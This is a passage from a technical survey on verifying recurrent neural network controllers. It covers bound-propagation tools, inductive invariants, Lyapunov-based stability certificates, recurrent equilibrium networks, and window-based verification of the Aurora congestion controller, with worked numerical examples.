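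*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent tool, DeepPrism. It selects planes for flatness as well as for a small enclosed volume. Flatness matters because many planes can enclose the same volume. In the example above, the a-coefficient of the best upper plane can range from about 0.07 to 0.15 without changing the average gap.

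DeepPrism proved 83 percent of images robust on four-step digit networks with 32 units and changes of up to 0.012, while Prover with single planes proved 45 percent. With seven steps, the figures were 53 and 14 percent. The preference for flatter planes is a likelier cause of the gain than choosing both planes together, to which Lin and colleagues partly attribute it. Their objective adds one term for the upper plane to another for the lower, and no constraint links the planes, so solving for each separately would give the same result. The gain was only one to three percentage points in most speech tests, and the difference on digits was also small when both tools combined several planes per product.

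DeepPrism can also divide each rectangle into smaller ones and combine their planes. For a two-layer network and changes of up to 0.02, using 16 smaller rectangles instead of four raised the share of images proved robust from 54 to 64 percent and the time from 22 to 38 seconds.

### General tools and splitting

POPQORN and Prover rely on bounds derived for particular network types. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, automated these derivations in the library auto_LiRPA. The library treats a network as a graph of elementary operations, each with its own rule for linear bounds, and carries the bounds backwards through the graph. In an LSTM, c(t) feeds both h(t) and c(t+1), so the algorithm adds the coefficients of the bounds passed back along both routes before continuing to earlier steps.

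Good bounds were not enough to verify an ordinarily trained LSTM. Xu and colleagues tested networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative, allowing up to six synonym substitutions per review. An LSTM with 84.9 percent accuracy had a verified accuracy of at most 0.6 percent. When they included the bounds in the training objective, verified accuracy rose to 76.6 percent and ordinary accuracy fell to 79.4 percent. A controller might likewise have to give up some performance to become verifiable, although controlling a plant is a different task from classifying reviews.

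*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) adds branch-and-bound to this approach. Its method, GenBaB, can split the input range of any nonlinear operation. A ReLU's range splits naturally at zero, but for other functions GenBaB computes good splitting points in advance and stores them in a table. Building the table took 761 seconds for an LSTM, but this is needed only once per network.

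Splitting helped LSTMs only a little. On the seven-step digit network from the Prover study, Prover verified 63 of 100 images, the general bounds without splitting verified 82, and GenBaB verified 84. An attack showed that at most 98 could be verified. On harder colour images with four steps, splitting raised the count from 16 to 20 for 32 units and from 9 to 14 for 64 units, but it raised the count from 4 to 60 for a feedforward network with sine functions, which are also curved. The large number of products in an LSTM may explain the difference. A seven-step LSTM with 32 units has 672 products, and each split narrows the input range of only one or two.

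The table summarizes the digit tests. Percentages in different rows are not directly comparable unless noted in the last column, because the networks and the permitted changes differ.

| Tool | Units per layer | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPQORN | 32 to 128 | 4 to 14 | Average harmless change 0.020 at 4 steps, 0.010 at 14 (32 units) |
| Prover | 32 to 128, up to 3 layers | 4 to 7 | 91% proved at 4 steps, 63% at 7 (changes up to 0.01) |
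| GenBaB | 32 | 7 | 84% proved, against 63% for Prover on the same network |
| DeepPrism, single planes | 32 to 128, up to 3 layers | 4 to 7 | 83% at 4 steps, 53% at 7, against 45% and 14% for Prover (changes up to 0.012) |

### Keeping the nonlinear functions

In *Verification of LSTM Neural Networks with Non-linear Activation Functions*, Moradkhani, Fibich and Fränzle (2023) pass the LSTM's equations to iSAT without using planes. iSAT solves logical combinations of constraints, which can include functions such as the exponential. Like the MILP solver for unrolled ReLU networks, it searches for a run that violates the safety property. It narrows intervals of possible values using each constraint in turn, and splits them when it can narrow them no further.

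Intervals have an advantage in checking, for example, whether σ(a)·tanh(b) can reach 0.5 when a is at most 0.5 and b is at most 1. The true maximum is 0.622 × 0.762 ≈ 0.474, so an interval calculation rules out 0.5 immediately. The upper plane given earlier allows 0.507 at the same point, so it cannot rule out 0.5. However, intervals lose the relationships between variables, and the solver has to recover them by splitting. In a long sequence, the number of splits can grow exponentially.

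Moradkhani and colleagues aim to verify safety properties of an LSTM's behaviour over time, which suits control better than verifying that a label stays the same. Their constraint format would also accept a plant's equations, including sines and products, without a separate relaxation for each.

### State-space layers

State-space layers are a newer kind of recurrent layer. In the simplest form, the update is linear:

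h(t) = Ah(t−1) + Bo(t).

The matrix A is fixed after training, so this update never multiplies two varying quantities, and zonotopes or star sets can track it exactly. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) gives a condition under which even simple intervals stay bounded: ρ, the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A, must be below 1. Each update then shrinks the old interval before the new input widens it. If the input adds at most w to the width per step, the limiting width is at most w/(1 − ρ), by the same geometric series as for the LSTM's cell state.

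The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the earlier two-variable loop, the rows of the matrix are (0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), so ρ is exactly 1 and the test fails, although the true state shrinks by a factor of 0.71 per step. A suitable change of coordinates can sometimes make the test pass.

The formal result covers only a small linear, time-invariant model. In the Mamba architecture, which *RoboDreamer* used to control a humanoid, the update coefficients depend on the current input, so the update again multiplies two varying quantities, the coefficient and the old state. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) describes formal verification of state-space models as largely unexplored.

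### From labelling a sequence to controlling a plant

The LSTM tests of POPQORN, Prover, auto_LiRPA, GenBaB and DeepPrism all use classifiers, so the resulting guarantees are open-loop. In a control loop, the tool would have to compute the range of each observation from the plant state and check that state at every step.

The work needed to include the plant model depends on the tool. POPQORN, Cert-RNN, Prover and DeepPrism need linear bounds for every nonlinear operation in the plant model. Prover would also need to be extended to handle a GRU controller, which Ryou and colleagues state is easy. In auto_LiRPA and GenBaB, an analyst can add the plant's equations to the graph if the library has rules for their operations. GenBaB has verified a graph that combined a network with physical equations, though without feedback over time. The network proposed an operating plan for power plants, and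 the equations were the electrical constraints that the plan had to satisfy. GenBaB proved all 22 instances for which an attack had found no counterexample, six more than it proved without splitting.

The plant should go into the same graph as the controller, unrolled over the whole horizon, to retain some of the relationships between x, h and c that separate ranges lose. But this graph grows with each step. The RAPTOR quadrotor policy has a GRU with 16 units, which adds 48 products per step. After 14 steps, or 0.14 seconds of flight at 100 decisions a second, the graph has 672 of these products, as many as the seven-step digit network. The quadrotor's own equations would add more.

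The width of the starting set is a separate problem, because a useful flight proof has to cover a range of positions, speeds and angles, whereas the digit tests allow changes of about 0.01 per pixel. If the memory starts from a single known value, only the plant's variables need splitting, so halving every range gives the 4,096 boxes counted earlier for the plant alone. Within each box, the ranges of the gate inputs are at first roughly half as wide, which reduces the gaps between the planes to about a quarter. At 32 seconds per box, the time Prover needed for seven steps of a digit network, checking them all would take about a day and a half on one graphics processor, or less on several, since each box can be checked independently. A second halving would multiply the number of boxes by 4,096 again.

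## Guarantees without a time limit: invariants and stability by design

At 100 decisions a second, a five-minute quadrotor flight takes 30,000 steps. Unrolling and set propagation can't follow a recurrent controller that far, because each step adds variables or loosens the bounds. An inductive invariant avoids this problem. It is a set that contains every starting state and that the loop cannot leave in one step, so checking a single step covers a flight of any length. The hard part is finding such a set that also contains no unsafe state. An analyst can search for one after training, or a designer can build the controller so that one is certain to exist.

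### Guessing bounds on the memory

Jacoby and colleagues search for bounds on the memory of a ReLU network that someone has already trained. Their tool, RnnVerify, assumes that the value of each memory unit after t steps lies between two straight lines, αt and βt, and looks for slopes that work. Take the running sum h(t) = max(0, h(t−1) + o(t)), which starts at zero and receives observations between −3 and 3. The claim is that h stays below 16 for five steps. Given the guess h(t) ≤ 3t, RnnVerify makes two checks:

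- The bound must be an invariant. It holds at the start, and if h(t−1) ≤ 3(t−1), then h(t) ≤ 3(t−1) + 3 = 3t.
- The bound must imply the claim. Over five steps it gives h ≤ 15, which is enough.

Each check covers only one step, so an ordinary verifier for feedforward networks can do it. The old memory value and the time t become extra inputs, with the memory value limited by the guessed bound. The resulting network has one more neuron than the original, whatever the horizon, whereas unrolling would copy the original five times.

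RnnVerify loosens the bound if the first check fails and tightens it if only the second fails. For a single memory unit, this is a binary search. Units in the same layer feed into one another, so loosening one bound can break another. RnnVerify therefore uses a MILP solver to choose all the slopes of a layer together.

A failed search doesn't show that the network is unsafe. The apparent violation may start from a memory value that satisfies the bounds but never occurs, or there may be no suitable straight line. An example in the paper's appendix illustrates this better than Jacoby and colleagues intended. A further unit sums the values of h:

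q(t) = max(0, q(t−1) + h(t)).

Since h(t) ≤ 3t, q is at most 3 + 6 + 9 + 12 + 15 = 45 after five steps, below the claim's limit of 60. Jacoby and colleagues propose the bound q(t) ≤ 9t. It is true for all five steps, but it isn't inductive, because it allows q(3) = 27, and the fourth step can then give 27 + 12 = 39, which is more than 36. A linear bound needs a slope of at least 12 to hold after that step, but it then allows q(4) = 48, and the fifth step could reach 48 + 15 = 63, so the claim remains unproved. The bound q(t) ≤ 1.5t(t+1) is inductive and keeps q below 60, but RnnVerify tries only linear bounds.

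The main tests used the six speaker recognition networks that Tran and colleagues later reused, with every horizon from 2 to 20 steps. RnnVerify proved robustness in 1,919 of the 2,850 cases (67 percent) and was inconclusive in the rest. The median time was 5.4 seconds and the longest was 95 minutes. Success depended heavily on the horizon. For the network with eight memory units, RnnVerify proved all 25 inputs robust over two steps, but only five over three and two over four. Jacoby and colleagues attribute this drop to the lines, which keep rising with time while the neurons' actual values usually don't.

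In its most impressive result, RnnVerify answered a 180-step query in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours. However, an analysis using exact star sets later found counterexamples to RnnVerify's answers on the same small network, so the fast result may not be a valid proof.

Bounds that grow with time prove a claim only up to a chosen horizon. A guarantee without a time limit needs a bound that doesn't depend on t. The running sum has no such bound, because a constant observation of 3 makes it grow forever. If the unit kept only half its old value, so that h(t) = max(0, 0.5h(t−1) + o(t)), the bound h ≤ 6 would hold at every step, since 0.5 × 6 + 3 = 6. According to Jacoby and colleagues, *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, 2020) computes invariants of this kind for the layers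 of a recurrent network, in the form of polytopes, which are regions with flat faces.

### Invariants of the whole loop

RnnVerify takes the range of the inputs as given. In a control loop, the plant produces the inputs, so an invariant has to cover the plant as well. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, present what they describe as the first sound algorithm for doing this without a time limit. The analyst supplies a set C of acceptable plant states. The algorithm computes every command the controller could issue if all its observations came from C, and checks that none of these commands can move the plant out of C.

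This check ignores which command goes with which state. In the earlier two-variable loop, let C be the interval from −1 to 1. The memory is an average of past readings, so it can lie almost anywhere in C, and so can the command. The check must therefore consider a command of nearly +1 when the plant is at 1, and it fails, although the real plant never leaves C. For a plant x′ = ax + u with commands of up to U in either direction, the check succeeds only if |a| + U ≤ 1, and such a plant would settle without a controller. The paper is a three-page abstract and reports no experiments.

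*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) keeps state and command together by using joint states. Its controllers have memory, and the tests use recurrent ReLU networks with one or two layers of 8 to 32 units. The plant can be nondeterministic, meaning the model allows several possible next states. The tool runs two searches for an invariant in parallel.

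One way to find an invariant is to begin with the starting set and compute R(0), R(1), R(2) and so on until a new set adds nothing to the earlier ones. In the two-variable loop this happens at step 4, where x = −0.25x₀ and h = 0. All of these pairs are already in the starting set, so the loop can't reach anything new, and the union of R(0) to R(3) is an inductive invariant.

The other search works inwards, starting with all joint states, feasible or not, and applying the loop until every remaining state meets the requirement. In the same example, the square where |x| and |h| are at most 1 shrinks to a quarter of its width in four steps. From step 4 on, |x| is at most 0.25 whatever the memory contained at the start. This search can therefore also cover a controller that restarts with old values in its memory.

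In the main test, a cart has to balance a pole indefinitely while staying within one unit of the centre. The controller receives the cart's position and the pole's angle but no velocities, so it needs memory, unlike the controller in the pendulum test of Akintunde and colleagues. For a controller with two layers of 16 units, the tool found invariants for all four angle limits in 5 to 12 seconds. It took less than three seconds to show that a controller with one layer of 16 units failed every requirement. With one layer of 32 units, the tool found an invariant for the strictest limit, π/40, in 41 seconds, but timed out on π/30 and π/10. A proof for the strictest limit also covers the looser ones, so this controller meets those two limits even though the search timed out.

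Puzzlingly, the inward search for the two-layer controller stopped at depth 1 for three of the four angle limits. Read literally, this means that every state in the model is within one unit of the centre after at most one step. But the paper allows cart positions of up to 4.8, and a cart can't get from there to within one unit of the centre in one short step. The computation presumably started from a smaller set, in which case the proof also depends on the loop never leaving that set. The plant was also a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart and pole, and over unlimited time even a small approximation error can matter.

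The tool also speeds up proofs over a fixed horizon. For a simulated lunar lander and a controller with two layers of 32 units, verifying ten steps took 396 to 553 seconds, compared with 1,392 to 2,241 seconds for the method of Hosseini and Lomuscio. This is about four times faster, although Hosseini and colleagues describe the gain as around an order of magnitude. The older unrolling tool timed out at six or more steps.

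### Networks whose memory fades

Invariant searches can fail or run out of time. Another approach is to use a network whose memory provably fades, so that bounds on the memory exist from the outset. Control theorists call a system input-to-state stable if its state satisfies

|h(t)| ≤ β(|h(0)|, t) + γ(largest |o| so far).

The function β describes the influence of the initial state and must shrink to zero as t grows. The function γ describes the influence of the inputs, and it is zero for zero input and increases with input size. In the two-variable loop, the controller's memory follows h′ = 0.5h + 0.5x, which is input-to-state stable because |h(t)| is at most 0.5ᵗ|h(0)| plus the size of the largest reading.

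Incremental input-to-state stability compares two runs, a and b, of the same network:

|hₐ(t) − h_b(t)| ≤ β(|hₐ(0) − h_b(0)|, t) + γ(largest |oₐ − o_b| so far).

The effect of different initial states then vanishes, and two different input sequences lead to states that stay a bounded distance apart (*Model predictive control design for dynamical systems learned by Long Short-Term Memory*, 2019).

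The incremental property is stronger than input-to-state stability. A single unit with input o and update h′ = tanh(2oh) is input-to-state stable, because |h(t)| never exceeds 0.5ᵗ|h(0)| plus four times the largest input. But if the input is always 1, a run that starts at 0.01 approaches 0.96 and a run that starts at −0.01 approaches −0.96. The two runs never converge despite identical inputs, like the two runs of the GRU that Wang and colleagues constructed. Such a controller could behave differently after every restart, even though its memory never grows large.

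Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, give a condition on the weights of an LSTM that guarantees input-to-state stability. The state here includes both the hidden state h and the cell state c, and each observation lies between −1 and 1. Let φ, ι and ω be upper bounds on the forget, input and output gates. Each is the sigmoid of the largest sum of absolute weights, including the bias, in any row of that gate's matrices. Let v be the largest sum of absolute values in any column of V₃, the matrix that feeds the old hidden state into the new content. The condition is

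(1 + ω)φ < 1  and  (1 + ω)ιv < 1.

The proof tracks S, the sum of the absolute values of all entries of c and h. The new cell state has size at most φ|c| + ιv|h|, plus terms from the observation and the biases, where |c| and |h| also stand for sums of absolute values. The new hidden state is at most ω times as large as the new cell state. Adding the two gives

S(t+1) ≤ (1 + ω)φ|c| + (1 + ω)ιv|h| + input and bias terms.

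If both coefficients are below 1, the old memory shrinks at every step and only the inputs and biases can sustain it.

An engineer can check the condition on a finished network or impose it during training, but it is strict. A sum of absolute values is never negative, so φ and ω are both at least 0.5, and the first inequality forces φ below two thirds. A cell therefore loses at least a third of its old content at every step, and after ten steps less than two percent of the original value remains, apart from anything that returns through the hidden state. Designers often start training with a forget-gate bias of 1 to help an LSTM remember, but a trained network that keeps this bias has φ of at least 0.73 and violates the condition. In return for this strictness, a network that meets the condition has a cell-state limit, derived earlier, of at most three times the largest amount that one step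 can add.

Bonassi and colleagues imposed the condition on a five-unit LSTM that predicts the acidity in a chemical reactor. Its predictions fit the validation data to 98 percent, but they do not report an unconstrained network for comparison, and the LSTM models the reactor rather than controlling it. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) relaxes an earlier condition of this type by first showing that the LSTM's state stays in a smaller set, then using the tighter gate bounds that hold there.

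### Stable controllers in unstable loops

None of these conditions on the network involves the plant, so, like input robustness, they don't guarantee that the closed loop is stable. The averaging memory in the two-variable loop is incrementally stable, but the plant still diverges if the motor is wired backwards.

A closed loop can also work well when its controller is unstable on its own. Xing and colleagues added a running sum of the position error to their tokamak policy. This sum isn't input-to-state stable, since a constant error makes it grow without bound. Adding it still improved tracking in simulation, because the loop drives the error towards zero and the sum stops growing.

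The small-gain theorem, a standard result in control theory, is one way to combine separate guarantees about the plant and the controller. If the plant amplifies commands by a factor of at most a, the controller amplifies observations by at most b, and ab is below 1, then the loop is stable. An upright pendulum has no finite a, because even the smallest push makes it fall. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to plants that are unstable without a controller, and a proof for them has to treat the controller and plant together.

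### A certificate for controller and plant

Gu and colleagues provide such a proof for a partially observed plant. The plant is linear in the basic version, and the controller separates its linear and nonlinear parts:

h(t+1) = M₁h(t) + M₂w(t) + M₃o(t),
u(t) = N₁h(t) + N₂w(t) + N₃o(t),
s(t) = K₁h(t) + K₂o(t),  w(t) = σ(s(t)).

Here s is the vector of inputs to the activation functions and w is the vector of their outputs. There are no bias terms, so the controller outputs zero when its input and state are zero. Substituting the plant's equations gives a joint state z = (x, h) whose next value is linear in z and w.

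The proof needs only one fact about the activation function. For tanh and ReLU, each output wᵢ lies between 0 and its input sᵢ, so wᵢ(sᵢ − wᵢ) is never negative. The certificate consists of a quadratic function V(z) = zᵀPz that is positive everywhere except at zero, nonnegative weights λᵢ, and a rate ρ of at most 1. Together they must satisfy

V(z(t+1)) − ρ²V(z(t)) + Σ λᵢwᵢ(sᵢ − wᵢ) ≤ 0

for all values of z and w. Since the sum is never negative for the real activation function, V(z(t+1)) ≤ ρ²V(z(t)). Repeating this from step 0, where the hidden state is zero, gives

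|x(t)| ≤ k ρᵗ|x(0)|,

where k depends only on P. If ρ is below 1, the plant returns to zero from every starting state. Control theorists call V a Lyapunov function. It also provides inductive invariants, because a loop that starts in the set where V ≤ r can never leave it. To prove safety, an analyst checks that this set contains the starting states and no unsafe ones.

The two-variable loop needs only a small change to serve as an example. Let the controller add a nonlinear push, so that

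s = 0.5h + 0.5x,  w = tanh(s),  h′ = s,  x′ = x − s − 0.2w.

Choose V = x² + h², λ = 0.5 and ρ² = 0.62. The left-hand side of the inequality becomes

−0.06(x−h)² − 0.2(x−h)w − 0.46w² + 0.5ws − 0.24s².

Completing the squares shows that this is never positive. The distance of (x, h) from zero is therefore multiplied by at most 0.79 at every step. The argument uses only the fact that w lies between 0 and s, so the same certificate holds if a ReLU replaces the tanh.

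This generality also limits the method. An activation function that always outputs zero satisfies the premise too, so the certificate can exist only if the loop is stable with every activation switched off. If the plant is unstable without control, the linear part of the controller must stabilize it alone. A plain recurrent network has no such linear part, because it computes its command entirely from activation outputs. It therefore can't have a certificate of this form for an unstable plant, even if it controls the plant well in practice.

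For a fixed controller, finding P and the λᵢ is a convex problem, which standard solvers handle reliably. Training also changes the controller, which makes the joint problem nonconvex. Gu and colleagues therefore replace the nonconvex terms with linear ones based on the previous solution. The resulting condition is stricter but convex. After each ordinary training step, they move the weights to the nearest point that satisfies this condition. The previous solution always satisfies it, so a valid controller exists at every step.

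The tests covered six simulated tasks, including a cart-pole, a steered vehicle and a power grid, using controllers with 16 hidden values and 16 tanh units. The certified controllers earned more reward than the same type of network trained without the projection step. Without that step, some runs diverged in every task except the vehicle, which is stable without control. However, the comparison gave the certified controllers an advantage, because the projection uses a model of the plant and starts from a Lyapunov function supplied by a classical design method, while ordinary training had neither.

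The number of unknowns in each projection grows with the square of the controller's size, and solving time grows with roughly the cube of the number of unknowns. Going from 16 hidden values and 16 activations to 64 of each would therefore multiply the time by about 4,000. The guarantee is also stronger for some tasks than for others. For the vehicle, ρ was 0.98 with 50 steps a second, so the bound shrinks by 64 percent every second. For the two pendulum tasks, ρ was 1, which guarantees that the pendulum stays near upright but not that it returns there.

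### Guarantees for a limited region

Real motors have limits, so no guarantee for an unstable plant can cover every starting state. Take x′ = 1.2x + u with commands between −1 and 1. Beyond x = 5, the state would grow by more than 1 per step without control, so no controller, with or without memory, can bring it back. For |x| ≤ 2, even the simple command u = −tanh(x) works, because tanh(x) lies between 0.48x and x and the next state is therefore at most 0.72 times as large.

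A regional certificate uses these tighter limits on the activation function, which hold only when its input is small. It must also show that the loop stays in the region where they hold, for example by using a set of the form V ≤ r. Zhang and Xu mention work on regional stability conditions for recurrent networks, which La Bella and colleagues also studied in 2025. The tighter limits exclude an activation function that always outputs zero, so a regional certificate is possible in principle for a plain recurrent network controlling an unstable plant.

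Gu and colleagues also need a region for their nonlinear pendulum. They treat the difference between x and sin x as an unknown function that stays within fixed limits, which hold for angles up to 1.4 radians. Their theorem covers every starting state if the limits always hold, but for the pendulum itself, the proof applies only to starting states from which the angle provably stays below 1.4 radians.

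### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Projection after every training step is slow for large networks. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, avoid it with a type of network that is stable for every choice of its trainable numbers. A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) updates its state much like the controller of Gu and colleagues, but its activations can also depend on one another:

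w = σ(Dw + Ch + Eo + b).

The network must solve this equation for w at each step, which explains the word "equilibrium". If D has nonzero entries only below its diagonal, the network can compute its units one after another, as an ordinary deep network does.

Every REN of this type is contracting, meaning that two runs with the same inputs satisfy |hₐ(t) − h_b(t)| ≤ Kαᵗ|hₐ(0) − h_b(0)|, where α is below 1. The proof applies the Lyapunov argument to the difference between the runs. Since tanh and ReLU have slopes between 0 and 1, the difference between two outputs of either function lies between zero and the difference between the corresponding inputs, as the certificate requires.

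The certificate exists whenever a matrix H built from the network's weights is positive definite. Revay and colleagues train an unrestricted matrix X, set H = XᵀX + εI with a small positive ε, and compute the network's weights from H. This H is positive definite for every X, just as x² + ε is positive for every number x. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore train the network while keeping it stable at every step.

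The same construction can also limit the network's gain, which is how much its outputs can change relative to a change in its inputs. Revay and colleagues measured how much accuracy the network loses under this limit when predicting airframe accelerations in vibration data from an F-16 fighter jet. The table shows the results for the version that computes its units one after another.

| Guaranteed limit on the gain | Largest gain found by an attack | Prediction error |
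|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| None, contraction only | 91.0 | 16.2% |

Contraction alone did not measurably reduce accuracy, since the REN without a gain limit predicted slightly better than an LSTM with a similar number of parameters. The strictest gain limit almost doubled the error. At that limit, the attack reached a gain close to the guaranteed bound, so most of the added error comes from restricting the gain rather than from looseness in the proof. The task was prediction, and the effect on performance in a control task could be quite different.

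A contracting controller doesn't by itself guarantee a stable loop. For a linear plant, Revay and colleagues solve this with the classical Youla parameterization. A conventional controller estimates the plant state and stabilizes the plant. The REN receives only the difference between the measured and predicted observations, and adds its output v to the command. Because v moves the plant state and its estimate by the same amount, it doesn't affect that difference. The REN's output therefore never feeds back into its input, and the whole loop stays stable for any contracting REN. If the plant model is wrong, v does affect the difference and the argument fails.

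In a simulated example with a limit on the command, a contracting network with 50 states and 500 neurons outperformed a linear one in the same role. It reacted strongly to small disturbances and more gently to large ones, while the linear network had to react to disturbances in proportion to their size, which left an error. The stability guarantee covers all disturbances, but Revay and colleagues enforced the command limit only on the disturbances they sampled for the optimization.

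### Policies that someone has already trained

Stability by design usually cannot verify an existing policy, so an engineer would have to train a different controller to get the guarantee. The RAPTOR quadrotor policy, for example, is a GRU, and its gates multiply varying quantities, so it fits neither the form used by Gu and colleagues nor that of a REN. Even a policy in the right form will usually fail the stability conditions if they were not imposed during training. Invariant searches can be run on the weights as they are, but the tools of Jacoby and colleagues and of Hosseini and colleagues have handled only small ReLU networks.

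One option is to train a certified network to imitate RAPTOR, just as RAPTOR itself learned by imitating 1,000 other policies. The proof wouldn't need a bound on the imitation error, because the certified copy would fly the aircraft instead of RAPTOR. Flight tests would have to show whether the copy performs well enough, and its certificate would have to cover the same wide range of quadrotors as RAPTOR.

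Revay and colleagues show that RENs can represent every stable linear system, every deep feedforward network and networks that act on a fixed window of past inputs. This counts against the objection's other assumption, that certified networks are less capable. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) presents a way to shrink a trained REN's hidden state without losing the network's guarantees.

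Contraction rules out permanent memory. In the robot arm task of Heess and colleagues, the target's position appears only in the first of 80 observations. If a contracting network then receives the same inputs for two different targets, the difference between its hidden states keeps shrinking. With α = 0.9 and K = 1, at most 0.02 percent of the difference remains after 80 steps. With α = 0.99, up to 45 percent can remain, which may be enough for the arm to reach the target. For the same reason, a contracting network cannot keep an exact running sum, although the leaky error integral of Sonker and colleagues, which keeps 90 percent of its value at each step, is contracting. The lack of permanent memory matters little for controllers that mainly estimate velocities or smooth out noise, but a controller that must remember a single early observation for an entire mission needs a different kind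 of proof.

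## Observation windows and memory with finitely many values

The influence of old observations fades gradually in a contracting network, whereas an observation window, like the five-step one on the Unitree G1 humanoid, drops each observation after a fixed number of steps. The network that takes the window as input is feedforward, so existing verifiers can analyse a single decision without modification. Over several decisions, the analysis must also account for the overlap between successive windows. Some controllers have memory that can take only finitely many values, such as a previous decision, so a verifier can treat each value as a separate case.

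### Overlapping windows

With a window of k observations, the network's inputs at two successive steps are

w(t) = (o(t), o(t−1), …, o(t−k+1)),
w(t+1) = (o(t+1), o(t), …, o(t−k+2)).

Engineers call this update a shift register. It only copies numbers, so star sets and zonotopes can represent it exactly.

Suppose a robot takes 12 measurements per step, its window covers 50 steps, and an analyst unrolls ten control steps. Each copy of the network has 600 inputs, so the ten copies have 6,000. But the ten windows span only 59 successive observations, so 708 of these inputs are distinct and the other 5,292 are repeats. If the analyst declares all 6,000 as independent variables, a single past measurement can have a different value in each of the ten copies.

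Ignoring the overlap is sound but can cause false alarms. Take a controller that outputs the change since the last reading, u(t) = o(t) − o(t−1), and a motor that adds up the commands. If every reading lies between −1 and 1, ten commands add up to o(10) − o(0), which is at most 2. An analysis that ignores the overlap allows every command to be 2, so it bounds the total at 20. A recursive analysis with boxes also gives 20, even if it carries the stored reading from step to step.

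The proof also depends on how the controller fills the window at start-up, before it has k observations. If it copies the first observation into every place, the ten steps in the example involve only 120 distinct measurements, but the copies make a moving robot look stationary. Filling the window with zeros can be worse. If a cart starts 0.8 metres from the origin and takes a reading every tenth of a second, a stored zero makes it appear to be moving at 8 metres per second. Either effect can last for k−1 steps, so a safety proof has to start from the fill that the controller actually uses.

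### The Aurora congestion controller

The most detailed work on windows concerns controllers for computer networks. Aurora decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. If it sends too fast, packets get delayed or lost, and if it sends too slowly, it wastes capacity. After each decision it records three statistics:

- The latency gradient describes whether delays are rising or falling.
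- The latency ratio is the current delay divided by the smallest delay so far.
- The sending ratio is the number of packets sent divided by the number that arrived.

The window holds these statistics for the last ten decisions, so the neural network has 30 inputs. A positive output raises the sending rate, a negative one lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged.

Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, present whiRL, a tool for verifying such controllers. Aurora originally used tanh, which their verifier could not handle, so they replaced it with ReLU and retrained the network. The new network has 48 hidden units and earns similar rewards. whiRL uses bounded model checking and treats the whole window as the state of the system. It makes k copies of the network, one per decision, and constrains each window to equal the previous one shifted by one place.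 Marabou, a verifier for feedforward networks, then searches for a sequence of k windows that violates the requirement.

The encoding lets the newest statistics take any values that the requirement allows, rather than modelling in detail how the internet responds to a new sending rate. A proof therefore covers every possible response, but a violation may depend on a response that no real connection would give. Eliyahu and colleagues also allow any history as the starting window, because a congestion controller should recover from any situation. For the requirements below, the entries in that history must still lie in the stated ranges. Aurora's latency and sending ratios are never below 1, so these proofs would not cover a window partly filled with zeros.

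They tested Aurora under two sets of conditions. In excellent conditions, all ten latency gradients are within 0.01 of zero, all latency ratios are between 1 and 1.01, and every packet arrives. In poor conditions, delays are just as low, but the sending ratio is always at least 2, so at least half of the packets are lost. This can happen on a connection with little buffer space, where excess packets are dropped instead of queued.

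Some of the requirements say that something must eventually happen. A run violates such a requirement only if it continues forever without the event, and no finite number of network copies can represent an endless run directly. whiRL therefore looks for a run that returns to an earlier window and can repeat from there. In a cycle of two decisions, the history must alternate between x and y, so its 30 entries contain only six distinct numbers. Eliyahu and colleagues point out that an endless run can also violate the requirement without repeating a window, which this search cannot detect.

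Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use k-induction in whiRL 2.0 to close this gap. They check whether the desired event can be absent from k successive windows, starting from any history. If it can't, the event must happen at least once in every k decisions, however long the controller runs. The table compares the results of the two studies.

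| Requirement | Eliyahu and colleagues | Amir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| In excellent conditions, the rate eventually changes | No violation found for k up to 10 | Not reported |
| In excellent conditions, the rate eventually rises | Violated at k = 2 | Proved for unlimited time with k = 2 |
| In poor conditions, the rate falls at once | Violated at k = 1 | Not proved |
| In poor conditions, the rate eventually falls | No violation found for k up to 8 | Proved for unlimited time with k = 5 |

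In the last row, the k-induction proof covers runs of any length. It needed five copies of the network and about four and a half hours. Bounded model checking took seconds for up to three copies, minutes for four to six, and hours for seven and eight, and it reached the 24-hour limit with nine. Eight copies contain only 384 ReLUs, and even a complete search at that length would have left longer cycles unchecked.

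The second row contains a contradiction. Eliyahu and colleagues found a cycle in which Aurora keeps lowering its rate in excellent conditions until it reaches the minimum and stays there. This cycle can repeat forever, so it contains sequences of every length in which the rate never rises, and k-induction should fail for every k. But Amir and colleagues report a proof within seconds for the requirement "as formulated" in the earlier study. The two results can't both be true of the same network with the same encoding, and neither paper explains the difference. The studies may have used separately trained networks, and Amir and colleagues found that Aurora networks with similar training rewards could behave quite differently on unfamiliar inputs.

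The requirement is weak even if the proof is right. A controller that alternately raises its rate by 1 percent and cuts it by 5 percent raises it in every second decision, yet its rate falls by about 4 percent every two steps. A useful guarantee would also have to limit the cuts. Amir and colleagues compute such a limit by binary search. They use Marabou to check whether the output can fall below a trial value in excellent conditions, then adjust the value until they have located the worst case to a chosen precision, which takes a few seconds. They call the result an invariant, but it only bounds a single decision and does not give a set that the loop can never leave.

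A similar search finds how high the sending ratio must be before Aurora always lowers its rate. For some of the trained networks, this threshold depended on the absolute size of the past ratios. Others failed only when the highest ratio in the window was at least twice the lowest. A network of the second type can react correctly to steady losses but incorrectly to fluctuating ones, so a test with constant conditions would miss the failure.

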